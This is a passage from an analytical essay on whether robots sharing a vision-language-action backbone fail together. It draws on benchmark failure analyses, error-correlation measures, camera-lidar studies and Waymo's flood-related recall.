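In *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, Yu and Qiu (2026) tested four policies after tuning. Three were VLAs (π0.5, Wall-X and SmolVLA), and the fourth was ACT, an older type of policy that learns only from demonstrations, without vision-language pretraining. The SO-101 is an inexpensive open-source tabletop arm with noisy motors, some play in its joints and limited ability to return to the same position. Yu and Qiu trained each policy on 100 human demonstrations of each task and then ran it 20 times per task,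 for 320 trials in all.

| Success rate | Move a pen | Sort blocks by colour | Pack snacks in a box | Put a pen in a holder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95% | 10% | 55% | 65% | 56% |
| Wall-X | 95% | 0% | 30% | 80% | 51% |
| ACT | 75% | 0% | 10% | 50% | 34% |
| SmolVLA | 70% | 5% | 10% | 45% | 33% |

Yu and Qiu concluded that unstable execution was the main source of failure. Of the 181 failed trials, 171 involved an unstable grasp, and 171 involved a loop in which the robot repeated itself without progress. They counted both as execution failures. In 130 failures, the robot acted on a wrong picture of the situation, which they called "state mismatch" and counted as a semantic failure.

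These categories overlap too much to show which kind of error came first. Yu and Qiu say they gave each failure a single main cause, but the percentages for ACT add up to 300%. At least 120 of the 181 failures must have involved both an unstable grasp and a state mismatch. In the packing task, all 59 failures had both of these labels and the label for loops.

The definitions make it even harder to tell what caused a failure. One of Yu and Qiu's examples of a state mismatch is a robot that misses an object and then moves its empty gripper to the destination as if holding something. This counts as a semantic failure, although it began with a bad grasp. A robot that keeps reaching for the wrong block might likewise be classified as a loop. The counts establish that nearly every failure included some physical trouble, but not that physical trouble caused nearly every failure.

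The four policies together succeeded at colour sorting only three times in 80 attempts, but this does not establish that they shared a semantic error. ACT never succeeded, and it has no vision-language backbone from which to inherit one. The task may have been hard for every policy, just as some inputs were hard for all the missile programs. An unstable grasp also occurred in 75 of the 77 failures, so the task largely tested grasping, although it was meant to test understanding.

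Every trial used the same kind of arm, so the benchmark can't show how failures differ between robot bodies. An arm this imprecise probably also produces more execution errors than an industrial one. Yu and Qiu caution that the pattern may not hold for other robots.

### Correct intentions and wrong ones

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) separated the two kinds of error more cleanly in *From Intention to Execution*. They ran several policies on 50 simulated tasks and recorded whether the gripper ever came close to the correct object, which they took as a sign of a correct intention. They also recorded whether it grasped the object and whether it completed the task.

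A fine-tuned version of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, approached the correct object in 84.5% of attempts, grasped it in 54.4% and completed the task in 30.4%. Fang and colleagues called this an intention-action gap, in which the backbone provides a good idea of what to do but the policy fails to carry it out. By their measure, only about 22% of the failures were ones in which the gripper never approached the correct object.

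That average covers a wide range. In about 2% of failures on the ordinary tasks, the gripper never approached the correct object. That share rose to about 68% in the hardest group, where the instruction identified the object indirectly and a distracting object lay nearby. For example, the policy had to pick up a carrot described as a rabbit's favourite vegetable, with a toy rabbit on the table. Both groups used the same policy, arm and controller, so the share of semantic errors depended mainly on the situations the researchers chose.

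In another hard case, similar to the solvent bottle, an orange lay next to a carton of orange juice, and all the policies often went for the wrong object. Before it was trained as a robot policy, PaliGemma, the backbone of π0, had shown considerable understanding of such scenes in simple question-and-answer tests. Fang and colleagues concluded that the training had removed some of the backbone's ability.

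Their measure is lenient. It counts an intention as correct if the gripper passes near the right object at any moment, regardless of where the policy meant to put it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) also found that a robot can seem to follow an instruction when it is only doing what the scene usually calls for. The experiment kept each scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different visible object. In simulation and on real robots, every policy still went mostly for the original object. The instruction had some effect on the network's intermediate predictions but little on the final movement. A high rate of correct intentions in ordinary scenes may therefore be a poor guide to what a policy does when the instruction conflicts with its habit.

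*Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (2026) also found many semantic errors on a real robot, a WidowX arm, classifying about 75% of failures as semantic and 25% as execution failures. In a typical semantic failure, the arm smoothly grasped the wrong object. This study counted repetitive looping as semantic, whereas Yu and Qiu counted it as execution. Under this study's rule, at least 171 of Yu and Qiu's 181 failures would have been labelled semantic.

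*APT* (2026) compared π0.5 with a new policy whose action head had received extra pretraining. Each policy made 20 attempts at chains of several tasks. π0.5 failed all 20, 12 times by doing the wrong subtask or switching at the wrong moment and 8 times by choosing the wrong object or place within a subtask. The new policy succeeded 13 times, and six of its seven failures involved the instruction. In a separate test of picking objects out of clutter, most of its remaining failures happened at contact or placement. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) reports a simpler semantic failure, in which a robot told to put a marker in the pink bowl took it to the blue one.

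| Study | Failures | Physical trouble | Error of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Qiu | 181, real SO-101 arm | 94% had an unstable grasp | 72% had a state mismatch |
| Fang and colleagues, fine-tuned π0 | Simulated arm, 50 tasks | 78% came near the correct object | 22% never came near it |
| *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* | Real WidowX arm | About 25% | About 75% |
| *APT*, π0.5 | 20, task chains | 0 | 20 |
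| *APT*, new policy | 7, task chains | 1 | 6 |

π0.5 appears on both sides of this disagreement. On the SO-101, 91% of its failures included an unstable grasp, while in the task chains none of them was physical. The two experiments differed in their tasks, hardware and training, and also in how the researchers classified what they saw. Nobody can take a single percentage from this literature and apply it to robots in homes or warehouses.

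### Execution errors that robots share

Even a reliable count of execution errors would not show how many come from a robot's own body, controller or site. Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025), in *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, tested four policies on the same two-armed ALOHA robot. When familiar objects were in new positions, two of the policies, OpenVLA-OFT and RDT-1B, usually moved the gripper to about the right place but then missed the grasp, in one task by less than a centimetre.

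With familiar objects in familiar positions, π0 succeeded in 72% of attempts, against about 13% for each of the other two policies on the same arms. The difference must have come mostly from the policies and their training, even though a near miss of this kind looks like a problem with the arm. The comparison is not entirely fair to the weaker policies, because π0 trained on each task separately and they trained on all the tasks together.

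If a company installed the same trained policy on a thousand ALOHA robots, many of them would probably miss the same grasps. Zhang and colleagues attribute the near misses partly to noise in the depth cameras and partly to errors in how the policies located objects. Noise varies between attempts, so it should cause scattered failures, but every robot running the policy would share a learned tendency to reach slightly too far to the left.

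Shared hardware can also cause the same execution error in many robots. If a gripper pad is too smooth to hold wet glass, every robot of that make has the fault, whereas a worn pad may affect only one robot. None of these studies separates faults in the policy from faults in the type of robot or the individual machine. That would require testing one policy in the same situations on several robots of each type.

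The sceptics' argument is therefore strongest when two makers' robots differ in both body and action head. It is much weaker within one maker's fleet, where the robots share the same hardware and usually the same trained action head.

### Changes after installation

The failures most likely to be truly local are those that develop at a particular workplace. Jayaraj uses the term "site drift" for the growing mismatch between the robot that passed its acceptance test and the robot now working in the customer's process. The causes include knocked cameras, shifted fixtures, dirt, and changes in the gripper's flexibility and in friction as tools wear. Each change may be small, but together they can turn the job into a different task from the one in the policy's training data.

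Jayaraj writes that before blaming the policy, technicians compare the last good cycle with the failed one, and often find a difference in the robot's position, the current its motors draw or the location of a fixture. Giving the model an accurate description of the robot's body helps at first, but those measurements begin to go out of date as soon as production starts. Correcting the motion can also cause problems. For example, a filter that smooths the commands can delay contact and make the robot miss.

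Drift should cause unrelated failures, because a fixture that moves in Ohio does not affect one in Bavaria. But Jayaraj gives no counts, so the share of failures that drift causes is unknown.

The model still determines how much drift a robot can tolerate. Suppose a shared policy starts to miss when a robot's camera has moved by more than five millimetres. Each site would pass that limit on a different date, and each fault record would list only a local cause, a knocked camera. But the failures would share an underlying weakness, and a more tolerant policy would have prevented them all. Drift can also happen at the same time across sites. If a maker installs several hundred identical grippers in the same month and they do similar work, many of the pads may wear out together.

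### When control improves

Execution errors may be common now only because robots are still clumsy. Suppose a robot fails 100 times in 1,000 attempts, 90 times through bad execution and 10 times through a semantic error. If better control cuts the execution errors to 10, the semantic share rises from 10% to 50%, even though there are still 10 semantic errors. A sceptic therefore can't tell from the original 90% alone how many errors the backbone passes on, because that share depends on the quality of the grippers and the control.

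Better control could even increase the number of harmful semantic errors. Suppose a robot misreads 20 bottles of solvent in every 1,000 but drops half of everything it picks up. It pours solvent into a glass 10 times, because it drops the other 10 bottles. If better control reduces the drops to one in twenty, it pours solvent 19 times with exactly the same backbone.

Control is improving quickly. In November, Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) presented Google DeepMind's latest VLA as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, says that across more than 200 tasks, success rates rose by 30 to 100% relative to the earlier baseline, depending on the type of task, and the robots worked 20 to 30% faster. Success rates rose from 0 to 93% for closing the lid of a toolbox, from 29% to 75% for taking down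 a hanging cup, and from 0 to 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. All three tasks depend heavily on contact, which is where the AIST survey found much of the remaining work.

The model also controlled Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed, with a success rate of 96%. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from another Chinese outlet, reports that a second model kept track of the workflow, and that Google has not disclosed the number of attempts or how long the tasks took.

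Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that after a few weeks of extra training, the system's performance fell only slightly when it moved to the real production line, according to 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*. This is a company's own assessment of one task, but it suggests that a new site need not cause many failures if the developers prepare for it. The assessment doesn't cover drift over months of use.

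These results fit the prediction that execution errors will shrink, but they do not show that semantic errors now make up a larger share of failures, because the published figures give only success rates, not the causes of failure. Dropping a bracket and picking the wrong one would both count toward the remaining 4%, but picking the wrong one would be more worrying for the other factory.

*APT* comes closest to comparing failures by cause before and after a change, and its results complicate the prediction. Extra pretraining for the action head, the part of the model closest to the motors, mainly corrected semantic errors. Failures to follow the instruction fell from 20 to 6, while physical failures went from none to one. That one failure doesn't show that the new policy was clumsier, because semantic and execution errors can hide each other. For example, a robot that goes to the wrong object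 never gets the chance to drop the right one.

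## Do a shared model's errors survive a change of body and sensors?

The backbone interprets the scene before the robot computes any joint movement, so the warehouse arm and the humanoid can act on the same mistake with different movements.

*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) points out that VLAs without a separate action head also inherit the backbone's understanding. π0-FAST is one such VLA. Its backbone outputs the movement as a series of symbols, much as a language model outputs words. Training π0-FAST on a new robot's movements therefore usually changes the network that interprets the scene, while a maker that uses π0.5 can choose to leave that network unchanged.

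There is some evidence that a backbone's internal layers show early signs of failure. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a small classifier to predict failures from those layers while the robot worked. At the same rate of false alarms, it improved early detection by up to 30% over the best learned alternative. This doesn't prove that the backbone caused the failures, because its features would also register a gripper starting to slip. Another hint comes from Yu and Qiu, who found that semantic failures on the SO-101 varied more between policies than execution failures did.

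Some wrong judgements depend on the body. *HumanCLAW* (2026) tested nine vision-language models that had to find, approach and use objects through a simulated body. Most failures came from poor awareness of the body and its position, rather than from perception or motor execution. The models stopped too far from the target, failed to detect that they were stuck, or sat down where there was no seat. Two robots could share this kind of error without both failing, because a backbone that judges a shelf to be within reach may be right about a long arm and wrong about a short one. But mistaking solvent for water is an error whatever body the robot has.

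### What fine-tuning can remove

Each maker trains the model further on its own data. This could correct an inherited error, depending first on whether the data include the situation that exposes it.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) separates two reasons why models trained on the same data fail together. One is chance in training, such as the random starting weights, and retraining may remove the resulting error. The other is a gap in the data, which retraining on the same data can't fill. If a fraction p of cases belongs to some rare type, the chance that n examples include none of that type is (1 − p)ⁿ.

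Suppose clear solvent bottles appear in one of every 10,000 recordings a maker might collect. A maker that adapts a model with 200 recordings has a 98% chance of having no such bottle in them. With 10,000 recordings the chance is still 37%, and with 30,000 it is 5%. Each further tenfold reduction in that chance takes about 23,000 more recordings. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this kind of growth in the data needed. Their theorem concerns yes-or-no classifiers, so it applies to robots only by analogy, but the chance of missing a rare example is calculated the same way.

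Including the bottle may not be enough. *LangForce* (2026) compared an ordinary VLA with a version that received images but no instructions, using the four groups of tasks in LIBERO. In three groups, each scene had only one task, and the version without instructions succeeded in 90%, 99.6% and 86% of attempts, close to the ordinary VLA's 98%, 99% and 92%. In the fourth group, several tasks shared the same scene, and the version without instructions succeeded in only 9.8% of attempts, compared with 97.4% for the ordinary VLA. A policy can evidently do well without learning what the words mean if each scene in its data has only one task.

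The same applies to the solvent. If every clear bottle in the warehouse recordings ends up in a box of drinks, training won't teach the model to tell solvent from water, however many bottles there are. The maker would need recordings in which the two liquids have to be handled differently. A company that trains its robots only to fold laundry would probably leave the error in place and not discover it until someone asked a robot to put away cleaning supplies.

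Fine-tuning can also introduce errors that other makers' robots don't have. Zhang and colleagues saw a robot respond to "put sponge in pot" by starting its dish-cleaning routine, which they traced to a pattern in the training data. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a policy that moved down in response to the word "red", regardless of where the red object was. Errors like these should differ between makers with different data, but makers that fine-tune on the same public recordings could share them even if their backbones are unrelated.

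### Measuring excess agreement

Suppose two models judge the same 1,000 scenes. Model A misjudges 100 of them, model B misjudges 200, and both misjudge 60. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to misjudge 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 20 scenes. The observed number is three times the expected number, and Bommasani and colleagues use this ratio.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a related measure called error consistency, which researchers first used to compare image classifiers with people. It looks at all the scenes on which the models are both right or both wrong. If a₁ and a₂ are the models' accuracies and c_obs is the observed share of such scenes, then

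c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

where c_exp is the share that chance would produce. In the example, only A is wrong about 40 scenes and only B about 140, which leaves 760 that both get right. So c_obs is 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82, c_exp is 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74, and k is 0.08 / 0.26, or 0.31. A value of 0 would mean no more agreement than chance, and 1 would mean that the models are always right and wrong together.

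Error consistency treats two different mistakes as agreement. If A mistakes the solvent for water and B mistakes it for lamp oil, both are wrong, but only a robot running A would pour it into a glass. Goel and colleagues therefore developed a measure called CAPA, which counts only identical answers as agreement. CAPA can use the probability a model gives each answer, but the version used here considers only the top answer.

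Suppose each scene has four possible answers, and A and B give the same wrong answer in 45 of the 60 scenes that both get wrong. Observed agreement is now 0.76 + 0.045 = 0.805. Chance agreement is 0.72 + 0.02/3, or 0.727, because two models that pick at random among three wrong answers match a third of the time. CAPA is 0.29. If the wrong answers matched in only 20 of the 60 scenes, CAPA would fall to 0.20.

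None of these measures shows what causes the excess. The 40 extra joint errors in the example might come from a shared backbone, shared training data or scenes that are hard for any model. To separate these causes, researchers have to vary what the models share.

### Shared data and shared parent models

Bommasani and colleagues studied models that perform different tasks for the same people, which resembles one backbone running an arm and a humanoid. They first varied whether the models for different tasks all learned from the same people's records or each learned from different people's records in the same source. Some models used 1,000 German credit records to predict whether a loan was good or bad, or whether its amount exceeded 2,000. Others used US census records to predict a person's employment, income or health insurance.

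The experiment covered four types of model, with 25 runs at each training-set size. Models that shared records generally failed the same people more often than models that didn't, though there were exceptions and the difference shrank as the training sets grew. Average error rates were almost identical in the two groups, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the effect.

The results for shared pretrained models fit the component-sharing hypothesis less well. Bommasani and colleagues trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Some pairs of models started from CLIP, a pretrained model that links images and text, and others had the same architecture but started from random weights. The hypothesis predicts more joint failures for the pairs built on CLIP, but the pairs trained from scratch had the most. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the models trained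 from scratch learned the quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected the models built on it from those quirks.

Joint failures were also more common when the researchers froze CLIP and trained only a simple classifier on its features than when they fine-tuned all of it. The same was true of RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on four text tasks. But a method that changed only 0.08% of RoBERTa's parameters did about as well at avoiding joint failures as full fine-tuning, so the number of changed parameters is a poor guide to how much of the original model's behaviour remains. The text tasks had no individuals in common, so the researchers could compare only groups on them.

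These results suggest that a robot maker that freezes the backbone will share more failures with other makers than one that fine-tunes it. They also give a reason to worry about shared robot recordings, because a company that avoids the popular backbones and trains from scratch on a public collection of demonstrations might end up sharing more failures with its competitors than if it had used one of those backbones.

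In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), two of whom work for the reinsurer Munich Re, fine-tuned eight pretrained image models on each of four tasks involving everyday objects, satellite pictures, clothing and handwritten digits. A pretrained model whose fine-tuned version did well on one task tended to do well on the others too. For example, the versions of the two VGG models made fewer errors than those of the two ResNet models on every task. Li and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model's errors spread to other models through fine-tuning.

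Their evidence supports a weaker claim. They correlated average error rates, with one figure for each combination of parent model and task, and the test images differed between tasks. The correlation shows that better parents have better descendants, but not that two descendants fail on the same inputs, because they were never tested on the same inputs. This still matters to an insurer, since a weak parent would raise the expected claims on every product built from it.

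In another experiment, where the models did face the same inputs, Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight different language models on one set of financial news sentences and found widespread correlation between the models' errors. No two models had the same parent, so the cause was probably the shared fine-tuning data, similarities between the parents, or sentences that were difficult for all the models.

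### Language models that give the same wrong answers

Much larger studies exist for language models, and their results matter here because developers usually build a vision-language backbone from a language model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the 60% figure that Gradient Institute quotes. It tested 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions and found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger group of 349 models, tested on 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

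In the study, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which accepts images, and its language-only relative Llama 3.1 70B gave the same wrong answer in 97% of the cases where both were wrong. Kim and colleagues note that this would be expected if Meta built the vision model from the language-only one. Adding vision to the backbone evidently did little to change its wrong answers to text questions.

Most of the agreement, however, did not come from a known relationship between the models. In the larger group, the rate of identical wrong answers was about 40% for pairs with different developers and architectures. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of their joint errors, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

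Comparing the models with random guessing exaggerates how much they share, because a question with one tempting wrong answer would lead even unrelated people to the same mistake. But tempting answers don't easily explain why more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they had different developers and architectures.

Goel and colleagues found the same trend across 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers in its group. Similarity, measured by CAPA, rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty accounts for little of the trend. If backbones follow this pattern, more accurate ones will give robots fewer semantic errors, but robots from different makers will be more likely to share the errors that remain.

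How often pairs of robots fail together doesn't determine how often the whole group fails together. Suppose four demands are equally common, and three robots each fail on two of them. If the first robot fails on demands 1 and 2, the second on 1 and 3, and the third on 1 and 4, any two robots fail together on a quarter of demands, as they would if their failures were independent. But all three also fail together on a quarter of demands, twice the rate expected under independence. If the third robot instead fails on 2 and 3, each pair still fails together on a quarter of demands, but no demand makes all three fail.

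Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, looked for this effect in 67 models from 21 providers, including the leading models of June 2026. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of 330 competition mathematics problems, while a calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. The result rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Chen found a similar excess in programming tasks. A regulator would need more than tests of two makes of robot at a time to learn how often every make would fail on the same demand.

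Suppliers' names are a poor guide to which models will fail together, but the models' ordinary writing may be a better one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, September 2026) uses 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. Tieman and Markou measured how much smaller two models' answers became when compressed together rather than separately. Texts that compress well together share structure. To remove the effects of length and character frequency, they compared the results with those for scrambled versions of the same answers.

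Tieman and Markou then tested whether this measure predicted how often two models gave the same wrong answer on ten unrelated sets of test questions. They calculated chance agreement from the other 36 models' mistakes on each question, which accounts for some wrong answers being more tempting than others. On all ten sets, pairs with less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers. The average correlation was −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and differences in meaning, so the measure explains only a small part of the variation. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors when the measure was held constant. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those chosen for diversity gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups.

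A robot maker could use a test like this to choose a second backbone as a check on the first. But the test may not work for backbones that interpret camera images, since Tieman and Markou tested only text.

### Different sensors

In the language studies, every model received the same input. But two robots see the same bottle through different cameras, and one may also have radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

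Extra sensors help only if the information they add affects the decision. Li and colleagues illustrate this with eight models that predicted Californian house prices, each missing a different one of eight facts about the area. All the models' errors were moderately or strongly correlated, most strongly among models that lacked a minor fact, such as the number of households, but still had the location and local income. Two robots with different sets of sensors would make similar errors if both relied mainly on an ordinary colour camera.

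Cars provide better measurements, because many research vehicles carry both cameras and lidar. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one detection program on camera images and another on lidar data from the same drives. For each of 187,544 vehicles, pedestrians and other objects, they recorded whether each program found it. The last two columns of the table follow from their counts, where ρ is the failure correlation for a single object.

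| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both would miss if independent | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

Camera and lidar errors are not independent, but the second sensor is still valuable. Within 10 metres, the camera program missed 18.7% of objects, while both programs missed only 5.2%. The correlation was also weakest at this range, which is encouraging for robots that handle nearby objects. The figures don't cover false detections or radar, and they describe two research programs rather than the software in a commercial car. The high miss rates include objects that were far away or mostly hidden.

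Hidden objects probably account for part of the correlation. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) examined three camera programs and three lidar programs on the same collection of drives. Distance affected the camera programs more, and a pedestrian's speed affected the lidar programs more, but all six did better when more of the object was visible. A parked van blocks both a camera's view and a lidar's laser pulses, so a pedestrian behind it is hard for either sensor to detect.

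Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?*, compared the effects of using different sensors and using different training in small image-recognition experiments. Views of a three-dimensional digit from different directions served as toy substitutes for real sensors. Even when the networks had different training data, architectures and starting weights, their errors had a correlation of about 0.60. Errors were less correlated, though still not independent, when the networks viewed the same digit from different directions. They could also force the average correlation down to zero during training, but the individual networks then became less accurate.

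Measurements of the dependence between real camera, lidar and radar errors are harder to find. Berk (2017) showed how to include this dependence when calculating the reliability of several sensors that vote. Berk (2018) still listed the size of the dependence between sensor technologies among the problems not yet fully solved. Cao and colleagues provide a figure for one pair of sensors and leave radar to later work.

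Separate sensors can also fail together because of faults in their software or calibration. Designers usually think of cases where only one sensor fails, such as when bright sunlight may blind a camera while radar keeps measuring distance. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that software faults can freeze or delay sensor data before the car combines it. A calibration fault can shift the apparent position of objects while each sensor still seems to work normally. A software update could introduce such faults to a whole fleet at once.

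All these results concern failures to see. Lidar would measure the shape of the solvent bottle and confirm that there was a bottle to pick up, but it could not identify the liquid. To prevent the error, the robot would need a sensor that can distinguish solvent from water, such as a barcode reader or a vapour sensor, and a model trained to use it. A car has the same problem if all its sensors detect water across the road and its software judges the water safe to drive through.

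### When a camera fails

A camera fault affects only one robot directly, but how that robot reacts depends on the shared model. In September 2026, Suh, Han and colleagues studied this with the models π0.5 and GR00T in *Blackout vs. Freeze*. Each simulated robot had one camera facing the scene and another on its wrist. They either turned one camera's image black, as when a hand covers the lens, or froze it, as when a connection fails and the model keeps receiving an old picture. They ran 450 attempts under each condition.

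| Successful attempts | π0.5 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera black | 28.9% | 51.6% |
| Wrist camera black | 13.1% | 12.2% |

Frozen images were worse, with success rates below 10% for the scene camera and below 4% for the wrist camera. They also made the robots more dangerous. In one group of tasks, π0.5 disturbed other objects in 5% of attempts with a black wrist image and 43% with a frozen one. Strong, sustained contact forces occurred in none of the attempts with the black image and 36% with the frozen one. GR00T exceeded a joint's speed limit in 3% of attempts with a black wrist image and 82% with a frozen one. A robot with a frozen image moved almost normally at first, but its movements went further astray as the image became more out of date.

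A real WidowX arm running π0.5 put a block in a bowl in all ten attempts with working cameras. It succeeded nine times with a black scene image, five times with a frozen one, and never when the wrist camera had either fault. The faults ranked in the same order of severity as in simulation, but the black scene image reduced success much less than the simulated results would suggest. Unlike in simulation, frozen images did not consistently push the real arm closer to its joint limits. The body and the task therefore affected how serious the fault was.

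Other sensors helped in some cases. When the scene image was black, a version of π0.5 that also received the robot's joint positions succeeded nine times out of ten, while a version without them never succeeded. Joint positions were not enough when the wrist image was missing, because they don't show where the block is.

If every robot running π0.5 tends to move wildly when its wrist image freezes, the resulting accidents are repeated failures, even though each starts with a local fault, as with the knocked cameras. Suh and colleagues did not compare failures between robots, so they can't say how consistent the reaction would be across makes.

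### A test on real robots

No published study appears to measure how often different real robots with the same backbone make the same accidental error. Attackers can sometimes design one input that fools several models, but that doesn't show how often ordinary scenes do. Zha and colleagues ran the same models on three different arms, but a success rate for each arm doesn't show whether the arms failed on the same scenes.

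The missing experiment would need at least two bodies and two backbones. It could use four robots: an arm and a humanoid built on backbone A, and the same two bodies built on backbone B. Both versions of each body would use the same fine-tuning data. All four robots would attempt the same scenes, with the same objects, lighting and instructions. Because many action heads include randomness, each robot should attempt every scene several times.

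The researchers would have to record which object the robot chose and what it tried to do, not just whether it succeeded. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* shows how to rule out unfamiliar motion as the reason a robot goes to the wrong place. Its tests rearrange familiar objects and instructions but require only movements that the policy already knows.

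Suppose each robot chooses wrongly in 100 of 1,000 scenes. If their errors were independent, two robots would both be wrong in about 10 scenes. But some scenes are hard for every robot, so even two robots with nothing in common might both be wrong in 25. Comparing other pairs with this one controls for scene difficulty. The table gives invented results for two simple possibilities.

| Pair of robots | Joint errors if they follow the body | Joint errors if they follow the backbone |
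|---|---|---|
| Different bodies, different backbones | 25 | 25 |
| Same body, different backbones | 50 | 25 |
| Different bodies, same backbone | 25 | 50 |

The real figures would probably lie between these extremes. If two robots with different bodies and the same backbone had no more errors in common than two with different backbones, that would be good evidence that the backbone adds little to the joint errors. The control would be imperfect, because backbones A and B may have learned from much of the same web data. Adding more backbones would help, and would also let the researchers estimate each scene's difficulty from models outside the pair, as Tieman and Markou do.

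The experiment could also show why errors disappear. The researchers could photograph every scene with both robots' cameras and give both sets of pictures to each model. If the arm's model stops mistaking the solvent for water when it receives the humanoid's view, the camera made the difference. If it makes the mistake with both views and the humanoid's model does not, fine-tuning is the more likely cause. Comparing frozen and fully fine-tuned backbones would also test whether the pattern Bommasani and colleagues found with CLIP holds for robots.

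Rare errors would be the main practical difficulty. If each robot chose wrongly in only 10 of 1,000 scenes, the same proportions would give about 5 joint errors for a shared backbone and 2 or 3 for different ones, a difference too small to trust. The researchers would need many more scenes or a deliberately difficult selection. If they selected difficult scenes, they would have to estimate how often each kind occurs in homes and warehouses before they could predict the number of accidents.

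## What have robotaxi fleets shown about shared errors?

Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, provide the best public record of thousands of robots running the same software. Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles in November 2026, apparently its entire driverless fleet, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). American law requires vehicle makers to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. Each report gives the number of vehicles involved, the maker's estimate of the share with the defect, and a dated account of how the maker found the problem and responded. Published studies of robot arms seldom have this much detail about failures outside the laboratory.

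Robotaxis are imperfect evidence about shared models because each company runs its own software on its own fleet. Their record can show an error spreading through one fleet, but not an error reaching several makers' robots through a common backbone. A robotaxi company can also correct all its cars itself, whereas a defect in a common backbone might require every robot maker to retrain and reinstall its own version. The companies also write the defect reports and can list only the incidents they know about.

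Waymo says its cars have had 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same cities. Two independent analyses support Waymo's claim to be safer, according to Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The recalls show how the remaining errors are distributed across a fleet, but they don't show that shared software is more dangerous than the alternative.

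### The flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The flood swept it away but injured nobody, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

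The estimate of 100% means that every car ran software that could slow for a flooded lane on a faster road without stopping, not that every car would have driven into that flood. Waymo, which could examine the software, concluded that all the cars had the same fault, although the report lists only one that had encountered the problem. To someone who only counted incidents, one failure in a fleet of nearly 4,000 would have looked isolated.

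This was a semantic error. The sensors found the water, and the mistake was in deciding what to do about it.

The recall covered two generations of Waymo's driving system. The fifth generation drives Jaguar I-PACE electric cars with 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. Waymo announced the sixth generation in 2024 for a van made by the Chinese company Zeekr, with 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. Waymo's own assessment found the defect in both generations, even though the sixth uses a different vehicle and fewer than half as many cameras.

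This is weaker evidence against the sceptics than it may seem. Only one car had the accident, and the report does not give its generation, so nobody has shown that both generations make the same mistake at a flood. Most of the 3,791 vehicles were probably fifth-generation, since another Waymo recall soon afterwards covered 3,871 vehicles of that generation alone. The two generations are also much more alike than a warehouse arm and a humanoid. Both are road vehicles with the same three kinds of sensor and software developed by the same company.

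Waymo restricted the whole fleet on the day of the accident. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. It also suspended its service in San Antonio for weeks, its longest shutdown, according to The Washington Times. These measures made cars less likely to encounter a flood, but did not change how they would respond to one. In May, Waymo told NHTSA that it was still developing the final remedy, and it appears not to have published one by late November.

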